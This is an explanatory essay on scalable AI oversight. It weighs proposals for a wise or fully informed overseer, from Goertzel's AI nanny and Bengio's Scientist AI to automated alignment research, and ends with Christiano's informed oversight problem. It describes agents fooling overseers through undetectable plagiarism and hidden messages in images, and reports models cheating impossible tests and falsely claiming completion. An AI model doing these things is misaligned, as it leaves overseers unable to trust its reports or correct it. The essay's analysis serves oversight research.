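# Relying on a Wise or Fully Informed AI Overseer: Partial Knowledge, Trust and Scalable Oversight

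## Overseers, agents and what each can know

AI oversight means evaluating what an AI system does and rewarding, correcting or stopping it accordingly. People do this, and increasingly other AI systems do too. Oversight is fairly easy when the overseer understands the task better than the system does, as when a teacher marks a child's sums. It is hard when the system produces more than anyone can read or works on problems its overseers don't understand. An obvious remedy is an overseer so wise or well informed that it misses nothing important. Whether that could work depends on what such an overseer would know and whether anyone else could confirm that it knew this.

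Suppose a hospital buys a surgical robot. The hospital's board members cannot judge surgery, so they ask the chief physician to watch over the robot. The robot is the *agent*, the system whose actions need judging. The physician is the *overseer*, a role that an institution or a second AI system could also fill. The board is the *principal*, which the overseer acts for and which decides whether to rely on her.

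The agents that now cause most concern are programs built on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that takes a broad goal from a human principal, splits it into tasks, acts through software tools, observes the results and continues until it is done. Under this definition, people also check the system far less often than it acts.

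Oversight differs from direct control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for measures that prevent a failure before or during the act, such as a fixed limit on how deep the robot can cut. An overseer detects failures, often afterwards, and arranges a remedy or changes the incentives. The two still depend on each other, because an overseer who sees trouble coming can avert it only if some control exists for her to use. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, draw the boundary more loosely and divide oversight into understanding the process and informed control over it.

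Both papers make understanding a condition of oversight. For Manheim and Homewood, the basic requirement is that overseers must be able to detect failures, and they point out that reviewers miss failures for two reasons. A second review helps when the first reviewer was merely fallible, but if reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that kind of failure, further review by people like them will not help.

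### What there is to know

An overseer needs to know about several things, and knowing a lot about one does not mean knowing a lot about the others. She needs to know about the world, such as the patient's anatomy and the state of the instruments. She also needs to know about the agent's reasoning, such as why the robot chose one incision over another. Informed oversight is the problem of giving an overseer everything the agent knows about the particular act she is judging. The entry *Informed oversight* in Arbital, an online reference work, describes the problem as hard even for an overseer smarter than the agent. One attempted solution it discusses is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes along with the act, but she must then understand something about how the agent's mind is built.

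The principals' values are a third object of knowledge. A patient may prefer a quicker recovery at a slightly higher risk, and knowing anatomy will not reveal that preference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier model in which an AI system can either act or let a human decide whether to switch it off. The human's advantage in that model is that she knows her own preferences and the system does not, and the system's uncertainty about them gives it a reason to defer to her.

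Finally, an overseer may not know its own limits. A physician who has never heard of a complication will not list it among the things she may have missed. Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no evaluator can certify the limit of what it can tell apart, and that doing so would take a sharper evaluator, which would have a limit of its own.

Overseers differ in how much they know as well as in what they know about. *Complete knowledge* means knowing every fact that bears on whether an act is acceptable. *Superior knowledge* means knowing everything the agent knows, and possibly more. A machine "knows" a fact, in this sense, if the fact can make a difference to its output, whether or not the machine understands anything. The two kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other. If the physician has every sensor reading that the robot receives,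 plus the patient's chart, her knowledge is superior. It is still incomplete if the patient has an undiscovered allergy to the surgical glue. Suppose instead that she knows every fact relevant to the verdict, but only the robot registers the temperature of its motors to a hundredth of a degree, which has no bearing on the verdict. Her knowledge is then complete but, strictly, not superior.

*Partial knowledge* means being unable to tell apart some situations that differ in ways that matter to the verdict. A physician who watches the operation on video, without the force readings, sees the same picture whether the robot pulls gently on a vessel or hard enough to damage it. The robot has the fact she is missing, but her knowledge can also be partial when nobody has the missing fact, as in the allergy case.

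*Unverifiable knowledge* is knowledge that an overseer has, or claims to have, and that her principals cannot confirm for themselves. The physician may be right that a rare complication calls for stopping the operation, but a board of accountants and lawyers cannot tell whether she is right or confidently wrong. This grade depends on what the board can confirm, not on how much she knows, so it can be combined with any of the other grades. Even quite limited knowledge can be verifiable, as when the board can send a scan to another hospital and compare the readings.

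### Partitions, and what "better informed" means

Partitions make these comparisons exact. An observer's *partition* divides all the situations that could arise into groups, with two situations in the same group if the observer cannot tell them apart.

In an example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability. She knows which version she has, but the assistant doesn't. Another program writes the deletion code, which is equally likely to suit only version 1.0 (legacy code) or only version 2.0 (modern code). The assistant inspects the code, which the user never sees. That makes four equally likely situations, and the table gives the value of running the code in each. Not running it is worth 0.

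| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

The user can tell the two rows apart, so her partition has one group for each row. The assistant can tell the two columns apart, so its partition has one group for each column. One partition is *finer* than another when every group in it lies inside a single group of the other, and an observer with a finer partition is better informed. Here neither partition is finer, because each party knows a fact that the other doesn't, so the two can't be ranked by how well informed they are. Mahran, who develops a theory of AI evaluation from partitions, expects most pairs to be unrankable in this way.

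This ignorance lowers the average payoff. If the assistant always asks permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and to approve on version 2.0, for an average of +1 over the four situations. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any request concerns modern code, so she can refuse on version 1.0, where it would crash, and accept the +5 on version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75, but the assistant sometimes acts without her approval. A single observer with both facts would run the code only in the two good situations and average 2.

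If the user reads the assistant's inspection report, her partition splits into four groups, one for each situation, and becomes finer than the assistant's. Her knowledge is then both superior and complete. If the example also included a fact that neither party could observe, such as whether a backup of the files exists, her knowledge would be superior but not complete. Garber and colleagues prove that when the human has superior knowledge, meaning all the information that the assistant has, the assistant can always leave the decision to her without loss, even if neither of them knows the whole situation. The proof assumes that both want the same outcome, that the human is perfectly rational and that asking her carries no penalty. The first assumption is in doubt for a powerful AI system.

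Partitions also strictly limit the verdicts an observer can reach. Mahran starts from the premise that whatever an observer computes from its perceptions must be the same for every situation in a group. A user on version 1.0 who has only her own information must give the same answer to the +3 and the −5, however long she thinks. She needs another distinction, which she could get from someone else, because two observers who pool what they perceive can separate every pair of situations that either could separate alone. The model simplifies by treating two situations as either distinguishable or not, while real observers often have a weak hint.

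### Learning from the overseer's scores

Many overseers judge an agent's finished acts, and their judgements also shape the agent through reward training. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers. In reward training, the model produces an output, the overseer (or a program that imitates the overseer's judgements) scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The algorithm cannot check whether an output deserved its score.

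The agent therefore learns from the overseer's mistakes too. Random mistakes do little harm because they tend to cancel out over many repetitions, but consistent ones add up. Partial knowledge produces consistent mistakes because the overseer gives the same score every time to situations that look alike to it. Suppose the physician scores the robot's practice operations from video alone. A quick closure that leaves a slow internal bleed looks neat, so the physician gives it 9 out of 10, while a careful closure looks laboured and gets 8. After enough rounds the robot closes quickly, although nobody wanted this and the robot need not have anything like an intention to deceive.

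Arbital's condition for success compares the overseer's score for an agent's act *y*, written *B(y)*, with the act's true value by the overseer's own standards, *U(y)*. Training on *B* is as good as training on *U* so long as the score is an efficient estimate relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent cannot predict where the score will be wrong. Once it can, training rewards acts that score well over acts with high true value. Garber and colleagues cite work by Lang and others in which this happens with human feedback. When raters see only part of the situation, training can lead a system to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

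### Trust and verification

The board *trusts* its chief physician when it acts on her verdicts without independent grounds for thinking them right. It can also *verify* her verdicts by getting such grounds, for instance by having a second surgeon review a sample of her decisions. Most real reliance mixes the two. A board that counts how many patients recover verifies only the part of her knowledge that affects recoveries, and trusts her on the rest.

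Manheim and Homewood want developers who claim to have oversight in place to publish the case for it or submit it to outside review, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the oversight is real or only for show. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a more demanding scheme. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work at an AI company and question the people responsible for it, as in an oral exam, without letting them use AI to compose their answers. If those people didn't understand the work, the company would have to pause every release that depended on it until they did. Auditors could check a random sample of the work. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure; if only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. The scheme has no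 track record yet, and it requires auditors with specialist expertise. A board that relies on their report is still trusting experts, which is an improvement only if the auditors are easier to vouch for than the people they question.

Software development already shows how far human checking can fall behind AI output. The AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, humans reviewed 68% of proposed code changes, down from 89%, and an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The rate at which engineers later reversed changes stayed flat, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality,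 although He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects.

A reviewer's knowledge can be partial simply because she lacks time. If she approves a change without reading it, she cannot tell whether it is good, even if an hour's study would have shown her. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human overseers well before AI systems produce work beyond expert understanding. Reviewers already get some of their understanding from AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers used it to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide the review. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public service. Its engineers had missed all of these bugs, so about two thirds would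 have got past both the engineers and the tool.

Errors of this kind are more serious when the work under review is itself safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing such research to AI agents could lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Researchers have been developing methods of *scalable oversight* for supervisors who could not reliably evaluate a system's work unaided. However, Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

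## The proposal to rely on a wise or fully informed AI overseer

People who hope that a knowledgeable enough overseer could keep powerful AI safe seldom set out their reasoning as an argument. Set out step by step, it needs four premises:

1. Some overseer knows, or can find out, enough to judge any act of the agent.
2. That overseer judges by the right standard.
3. Its verdicts take effect, so the agent does not do what the overseer forbids.
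4. The overseer's principals can tell that premises 1 and 2 hold.

The conclusion is that oversight of the agent can rest on that overseer.

In the hospital, this means that the chief physician can tell good surgery from bad, she wants the right things for the patients, the robot stops when she tells it to, and the board has good reason to trust her knowledge and values. If premise 4 fails, the patients may still be safe, but only by luck, because the board would have relied just as readily on an incompetent physician.

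Premise 3 is partly an engineering matter, since a verdict can prevent an action only if it arrives in time. Meeting this premise also has a drawback, because an overseer that can stop a powerful agent is itself very powerful. Premises 1 and 4 need the longest examination and are covered in later sections. How demanding each premise is depends on the kind of overseer proposed, and the proposals differ enormously.

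### What the proposed overseers would know and do

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI overseer for the whole planet. He feared that technology would let small groups do more damage with fewer resources, and that humans would become less able to monitor it. He thought nobody could halt the advance of technology, and didn't want to hold it back forever. His "AI nanny" would keep things under control while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, a period of runaway change driven by machines far smarter than humans.

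The AI nanny would exceed humans in intelligence by about as much as humans exceed apes. It would get its information from worldwide surveillance, both online and physical, and would act through a huge force of robots and through connections to factories, buildings and cars. Its built-in goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, although the abstract of a later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently.

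Critics told Goertzel that nobody could specify such goals precisely. He agreed that this was a tough problem. As a partial remedy, he proposed giving the nanny another goal of staying open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it had misread its goals, but he conceded that it might misread that one too. He defended the plan as possibly better than the alternatives, but did not claim it was safe. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more damaging objection. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals reliably stay good for people. Goertzel's case depends on the nanny being much easier to build than a Friendly AI.

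In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) proposed many overseers with narrow jobs. They argued that AI systems keep learning after release, so the systems may drift from their programmers' guidelines in ways no human could track in real time. "AI guardians" would track this drift instead. One kind would monitor a self-driving car to make sure it didn't learn to speed from the human drivers around it. Another would investigate a series of drone crashes, and a third would audit the software that recommends treatments in intensive care. "Ethics bots" would infer a person's moral preferences from records of their past behavior and use them to guide the machines that person owned.

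These guardians need not be smarter than the systems they watch. The Etzionis compare them to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. They add the condition that the watched system must not be able to outwit the guardian. This condition greatly weakens the comparison for a very capable agent, which, unlike an electric current, might learn how its guardian works.

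Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped found modern machine learning, has been developing an overseer that would have knowledge but no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would form theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how probable a statement is. Other AI systems would submit their proposed actions to it, and it would estimate the probability that each action breaks at least one plausible reading of a safety rule. If that probability passed a set threshold, it would block the action. If the rule were "do not harm the patient", a closure that saved her life but left her in constant pain would count as risky, because on one plausible reading it is harm. Scientist AI could also refer doubtful cases to people. They say more research is needed on whether it could guarantee safety against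 an agent that hides its goals.

In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio leads, released a formal argument for trusting the predictor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The argument relies on two features of training. First, the training data would record "someone claimed X" separately from "X", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say rather than imitate it. Second, training would never reward a prediction for its effects in the world, so it would not favour predictions that steer events.

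They then prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group that does equally well on the training objective, and *C* is the factor by which training could increase that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were a thousand, the limit would be one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together, and training does not favour these. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) itself describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions.

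The limit also covers only the danger that the predictor has goals of its own. It leaves out mistakes caused by too little data and misuse by people. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the predictor may withhold knowledge but maintains that it won't lie. In a guardrail, withholding knowledge about a danger could do as much harm as a lie unless the system blocks anything it cannot confirm is safe. Bengio has since told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the same mathematics could be used to build an agent with similar guarantees. The July argument doesn't extend to such an agent, which would be a different system.

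### Handing safety research to AI

AI companies have a plan that initially requires less than any of these designs but may eventually require more. Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2022, Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, proposed that people first build an AI system good enough at this research and trustworthy enough to help align its more capable successors. According to Transformer's April 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Leike considers building such a system much easier than aligning an AI smarter than humans. He also admits that alignment is still in "easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman.

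In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith makes the fullest case for the plan. Human researchers are few and slow, so if AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on people, safety work will fall behind. Carlsmith also argues that an AI able to match top human experts at alignment research, and to do so safely, is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who thinks humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided should therefore think they could build this AI, which could then help them do the remaining work quickly.

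He distinguishes this milestone from *hand-off*, where people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. A laboratory could let AI systems run the research while people evaluated the results and stepped in only when they found a problem, so the overseer would still be partly human.

People can evaluate such research by examining the product or the process that produced it. With human colleagues, they do both. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, so she reads it less suspiciously. It is harder to have that assurance about an AI, so people have to scrutinize the paper itself more closely. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental work, because science has a good record of checking it, and about work that formal proof can check. He is more worried about conceptual questions,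 where people can often test an answer only by thinking hard about it. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the ways of checking everything else.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* examines this weakness in a plan where each AI agent supplies evidence that the next is safe, and people do less at every step. Somebody must combine all the evidence into one estimate of risk, but the pieces of evidence are not independent. Suppose that ten safety tests each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million if the misses are independent, but could be as high as 20% if the tests share a blind spot. AI researchers built from the same model and trained on the same data are likely to share blind spots, and training on human approval will tend to leave the errors that human reviewers are worst at catching.

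Most sciences recover from errors like these because later experiments expose them. Alignment research may not be able to, since the experiment that exposes an overconfident safety estimate could be the release of a dangerous system. The paper also reports that on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch much of this fairly easily, but that might not be true in alignment research.

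Seth Herd, an alignment researcher whom Transformer interviewed, doubts that a chatbot's good behaviour is much evidence of how a far more capable system would behave when working independently. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points to a cause in training, where a model loses reward for drawing attention to faults in its own work. Both points show why Carlsmith's comparison is less conclusive than it seems, though neither shows that the plan must fail. A goal can be easier than another and still be out of reach, and a laboratory that built a trustworthy AI researcher would still have to recognise it as trustworthy, which is premise 4.

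Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours automated researchers with people kept in the loop, and said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

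### Could any overseer know enough?

Goertzel's nanny would need to know more about daily life than any government ever has. The classic reason to doubt that this is possible comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argued against central economic planning on the ground that a planner could never collect the necessary facts. A planner would have to know, for example, that one machine stands idle this week and that a certain ship is about to leave half empty. Millions of people each know a few such facts, and many are out of date before anyone could report them. Market prices let people act on this knowledge without gathering it in one place. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users use less of it, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage.

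Two later additions strengthen the argument. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi stressed that much knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. An experienced surgeon can feel that tissue is about to tear but may be unable to explain how she knows. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown. A baker finds out whether a street has enough customers for a bakery by opening one, and until someone acts, there may be no fact for a planner to collect.

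In 1967 the economist Oskar Lange replied that a computer could solve a planner's equations in less than a second, but Hayek's main point was that the planner could not get the data. A better reply is that machines now collect the data too. Phones, payment systems and sensors record many of the passing local facts that Hayek thought no centre could have. Machine learning has also weakened the argument from tacit knowledge, because a model can learn a skill from thousands of recorded examples without anyone stating the rules. A system trained on recordings of surgical operations, including the forces on the instruments, might learn to predict a tear.

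The reply is much weaker for facts that only action creates. No amount of past data can determine how people will use a new product, or how they will respond to being watched by a nanny. Data collection also depends on the people who supply the data, and some of them gain by hiding or falsifying it. The agents under oversight have better computers too, and the overseer needs to predict their plans.

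How much this matters depends on the overseer's job. A planner must decide what everybody should do, but many overseers need only decide whether one proposed act is acceptable, which can take very little knowledge. For example, a monitor that holds a car to the speed limit needs the car's speed and the limit. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against the nanny but weak against a guardian with a narrow task. I still think it is a serious objection to premise 1 as stated, which requires the overseer to judge *any* act of a capable general agent, because such an agent will act in places nobody has recorded and cause things that have never happened before.

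An overseer can also make up for missing knowledge with caution, and refuse whatever it cannot clear. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows what this would cost even an ideal reasoner. The reasoner starts with a set of theories about the world, gives each a weight, and updates the weights as data arrive. One of the theories is true, but the reasoner doesn't know which. For each theory, multiply its current weight by the probability of harm it predicts for an action, and take the largest product. The paper proves that the true probability of harm is at most

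largest product ÷ (*δ* × the true theory's starting weight),

where *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

If the true theory started with a weight of one in a thousand and *δ* is 1%, the divisor is one in 100,000. To guarantee that the risk of harm stays below 1%, the largest product must stay below one in ten million. A far-fetched theory with a weight of one in a million would therefore block an action if it predicted that the action was certain to cause harm. An overseer this careful would forbid many harmless actions. There is no guarantee if the true theory was never in the set. LawZero's later argument has a similar limit. Bengio and colleagues promise safety relative to what the predictor could infer from its data, and they leave open whether the data reveal the relevant dangers.

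### Being informed and being wise

Suppose premise 1 holds anyway and the overseer has every fact it needs. Two physicians with all the facts can still disagree about whether a quicker recovery is worth the added risk, and premise 2 is about which of them judges well.

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once, including how each person's experience feels. Firth evidently didn't think that knowledge was enough, because he also required the observer to be impartial, free of particular passions, consistent and otherwise normal. It is unclear what "normal" would mean for an AI. A human with all that knowledge would still have human reactions, but an AI could react in almost any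 way, depending on its training. Nothing in the definition ensures that two ideal observers would agree, even if both were human.

A related idea in philosophy is that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, turned a version of this into a goal for a superintelligent AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and it would act on those wishes where they agree. To work this out, it might need a complete readout of people's brain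 states. Its powers would have almost no fixed limits, but Yudkowsky meant the arrangement as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or shut down.

Full information looks easy to acquire in the example of Fred's boxes because Fred lacks only one fact, and learning it doesn't otherwise change him. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that full information about a whole life is harder to acquire. A person may have to live a life to know what it is like, and some lives include not knowing about the others. For example, a fully informed person would need first-hand knowledge of growing up in a closed religious community, but someone who remembers a hundred other lives can't have the experience of a member who has never known anything else. Wiping her memory between lives would solve that problem, but she would eventually have to remember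 them all at once to compare them, and nobody knows what that would do to her judgement.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asked why the opinion of a person's fully informed self should count. What people notice and care about depends on their character and history. If you absorbed all possible information, you might change so much that we could learn very little about who you are now from your new preferences. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants good hunting and the rank of chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game eventually dies out. It's hard to see in what sense the scientist's wish is what the hunter really wanted.

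Yudkowsky anticipated much of this. He uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible. He uses *spread* for how unpredictable the extrapolation is, and *muddle* for how far it contradicts itself. All three should weaken the AI's influence, and should weaken instructions ("do this") much faster than prohibitions ("don't do that"). If the uncertainty grows too great, the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. This makes an overseer that mainly vetoes easier to justify than one that steers. But it doesn't answer Rosati, because there must still be a reason to count a veto as the person's own, and a stranger's warnings have no special claim on her just because she might have become that stranger.

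Scientist AI makes a smaller claim. Its training data would record that someone said torture is wrong, which is true whatever the status of the moral claim, and Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that nothing guarantees the system will arrive at the moral truth. The guardrail would therefore have to rely on a safety rule that people wrote. It could account for ambiguity in the rule, but if the rule left out something important under every plausible reading, the guardrail would leave it out too.

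Psychologists and computer scientists have recently suggested a more modest kind of wisdom for machines. *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), by Samuel Johnson and colleagues including Bengio, describes human wisdom as a set of strategies for problems too novel or uncertain to solve by analysis. The central strategies are for managing one's own thinking, such as recognising the limits of what one knows, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. The paper argues that AI systems are especially poor at managing their own thinking. The evidence in Transformer is consistent with this. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 saw it miss glaring problems in its own work that it identified at once when they asked, and a study from spring 2026 found that language models tend to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they are.

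An overseer that knew its limits would be valuable even if it had no deep insight into morality. It could pass hard cases to people, who could use its confidence to decide when to rely on its judgment. But it would have to judge its limits correctly, and Mahran argues that no evaluator can certify its own limits. Humility also wouldn't settle whether a quick recovery matters more than a safe one, so somebody would still have to decide.

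### Why knowing better doesn't confer authority

Plato thought that the people who know best should rule. In the *Republic*, he compares a city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm. None of them has learned navigation, and they dismiss the one real navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato would give power to philosophers, after an education that lasts until they are fifty and ends in knowledge of the good. He would also bar the ruling class from owning private property or having families of their own, so that its members have little to gain from misrule. In terms of the four premises, the education is meant to secure knowledge and the ban on property is meant to protect the standard. The story of the ship also shows the difficulty with premise 4, since the sailors can't recognize the real navigator.

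In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund accepts, for the sake of argument, that political questions have true answers and that some people know them better than others. He denies that this knowledge entitles those people to rule. A doctor who knows what is best for you still may not operate on you against your will. Estlund says that moving from "she knows better" to "she may command" requires a further moral premise. He holds that nobody may have power over others on grounds that some reasonable people could reject, and reasonable people will always be able to dispute who the experts are. The same objection would apply to an AI with an excellent record.

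The best reply starts from the fact that the overseer commands a machine. When the chief physician stops the robot, nobody supposes that the robot had a right to carry on. The board gave her that power and can take it away. It appointed her for her knowledge, but her authority comes from the appointment. The Etzionis' guardians fit this pattern because people have the final say over them and can switch them off. So does a Scientist AI guardrail, as long as its owners can change its threshold or remove it. Estlund's objection does not apply to such arrangements, provided that the board itself has a right to make decisions that affect patients.

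It applies fully once the verdicts bind people. The nanny would stop people from building technologies, even though many of them never agreed to its rule. Its defender could appeal to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate, roughly, when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. On this view, superior competence can directly support a claim to authority. If the nanny prevented disasters that everyone has reason to avoid, people would have reason to obey it.

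Raz exempts matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, and how humanity should develop over the next two centuries is a strong candidate. Goertzel's inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose gives some protection, but not to minorities, and the AI nanny itself would judge what the majority would oppose. Yudkowsky's rule for ordinary human helpers is stricter: if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision, because people are too unreliable in judging what others really want and too inclined to interfere. He doesn't apply this rule to an all-powerful AI that could grant Fred a fatal wish, since granting it would amount to killing him. That exception is easiest to accept when the danger is certain and Fred would thank the AI as soon as he understood. But in the cases that make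 an overseer seem necessary, Fred can't check the danger for himself, and he has only the AI's word that he would one day be grateful.

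## Why knowing more than the agent may not be enough

The first premise of the proposal requires an overseer who can judge any act of the agent. An overseer with complete knowledge could do this, but no real overseer has complete knowledge. Knowing more than the agent is a more modest requirement, but it may not be enough. It looks sufficient because the agent apparently can't get an overseer who knows everything it knows to approve a bad act. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, argued for such an overseer in a 2016 post, *Adequate oversight*. In another post from that year, *The informed oversight problem*, he explained how this kind of oversight can fail.

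### The case for a better informed overseer

Suppose the overseer scores each act with her honest estimate of its value, based on whatever evidence she has. The agent may not know what evidence that is, so it weighs the possibilities. The score it expects for an act *y* is

Σ P(*e*) × V(*y*, *e*),

summed over every body of evidence *e* that the overseer might have. P(*e*) is the agent's probability that she has that evidence, and V(*y*, *e*) is the value she would then put on the act. An agent that maximises its reward picks the act with the largest sum.

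Say a surgical robot has the patient's scan, and 40% of patients with such a scan have a clotting disorder. A quick closure scores 10 if the patient's blood clots normally and −5 if it doesn't, while a slow closure scores 3 either way. The robot expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4 from the quick closure and 3 from the slow one, so it closes quickly. The physician has the same scan and also a blood test that reveals the disorder. She would have made the same choice as the robot if she had known only what it knew.

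This agreement holds when the overseer's partition is finer than the agent's, because her evidence then includes all of the agent's evidence and V(*y*, *e*) is already the best estimate anyone could make from what the two of them know. The agent averages these estimates, weighting each by its probability. By the law of total expectation, that average equals the estimate one would make from the agent's evidence alone. Given what the agent knows, an act's expected score is therefore its expected value by the overseer's standard, so an agent that maximises expected score also maximises that expected value.

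The result changes if the robot has the blood test and the physician doesn't. She gives every quick closure a 4 and every slow one a 3, so the robot gets a higher score by closing quickly, even on a patient it knows will bleed. The average value is 4. If she had seen the test too, the robot would have closed slowly on the patients with the disorder, and the average would have been 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2.

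The argument assumes that the two parties start from the same probabilities and that the agent can't tamper with the evidence or the score. It also guarantees only the best the agent can do with what it knows. In the first version of the example, the robot still closes quickly on patients with the disorder because it doesn't know who they are, so the physician would have to tell it or stop it. Christiano's main worry, however, is the assumption that a smarter overseer has the finer partition at all.

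### What the agent learns while choosing

The calculation assumes that the agent's information is fixed before it acts. But an agent that has to design its act learns more as it does so, including facts about the act itself. Because the overseer took no part in that work, she may lack a fact that decides the verdict, even if she knows more about the world and reasons better than the agent.

Christiano gives the example of plagiarism. Suppose the overseer asks for an original story, and the agent hands in an obscure one with the names changed. To catch this, she would have to find the source among all the books ever written, while the agent only had to copy it. Even if she were a better writer and critic than the agent, she would still give a well-made copy a high score.

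Arbital gives a case in which the missing fact is mathematical. The overseer wants part of a solution to a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, and a partial grid is valuable only if somebody could complete it. The agent works out one solution and outputs part of it. The overseer can solve the puzzle herself, but her solutions mostly disagree with the agent's partial grid, so she can't use them to tell whether that grid can be completed. The agent found a full solution but left out the rest of it, which would have made checking easy, so the common assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing it may not hold here.

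In a third case, the agent makes pictures of cats that may contain hidden messages. If the overseer can't detect the messages, its scores can't teach the agent to leave them out.

*The informed oversight problem* makes this exact with a query model, where the agent and the overseer can both query a function O. Given any string, O returns another string that looks random, and the only way to learn that string is to query O. An output is worthless if it equals O(*zxx*) for some string *x*, where *zxx* is *z* followed by *x* twice. All other outputs have their ordinary value. The agent can choose an *x*, make a single query and output the result. The overseer can't tell this output from any other string, so she gives the full reward for a worthless answer.

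Greater ability barely helps her. If *x* is 100 binary digits long, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities. An overseer who could make a trillion queries for each one the agent makes would find the right *x* about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Arbital mentions a similar function used in practice, SHA-256, which is standard in cryptography, easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

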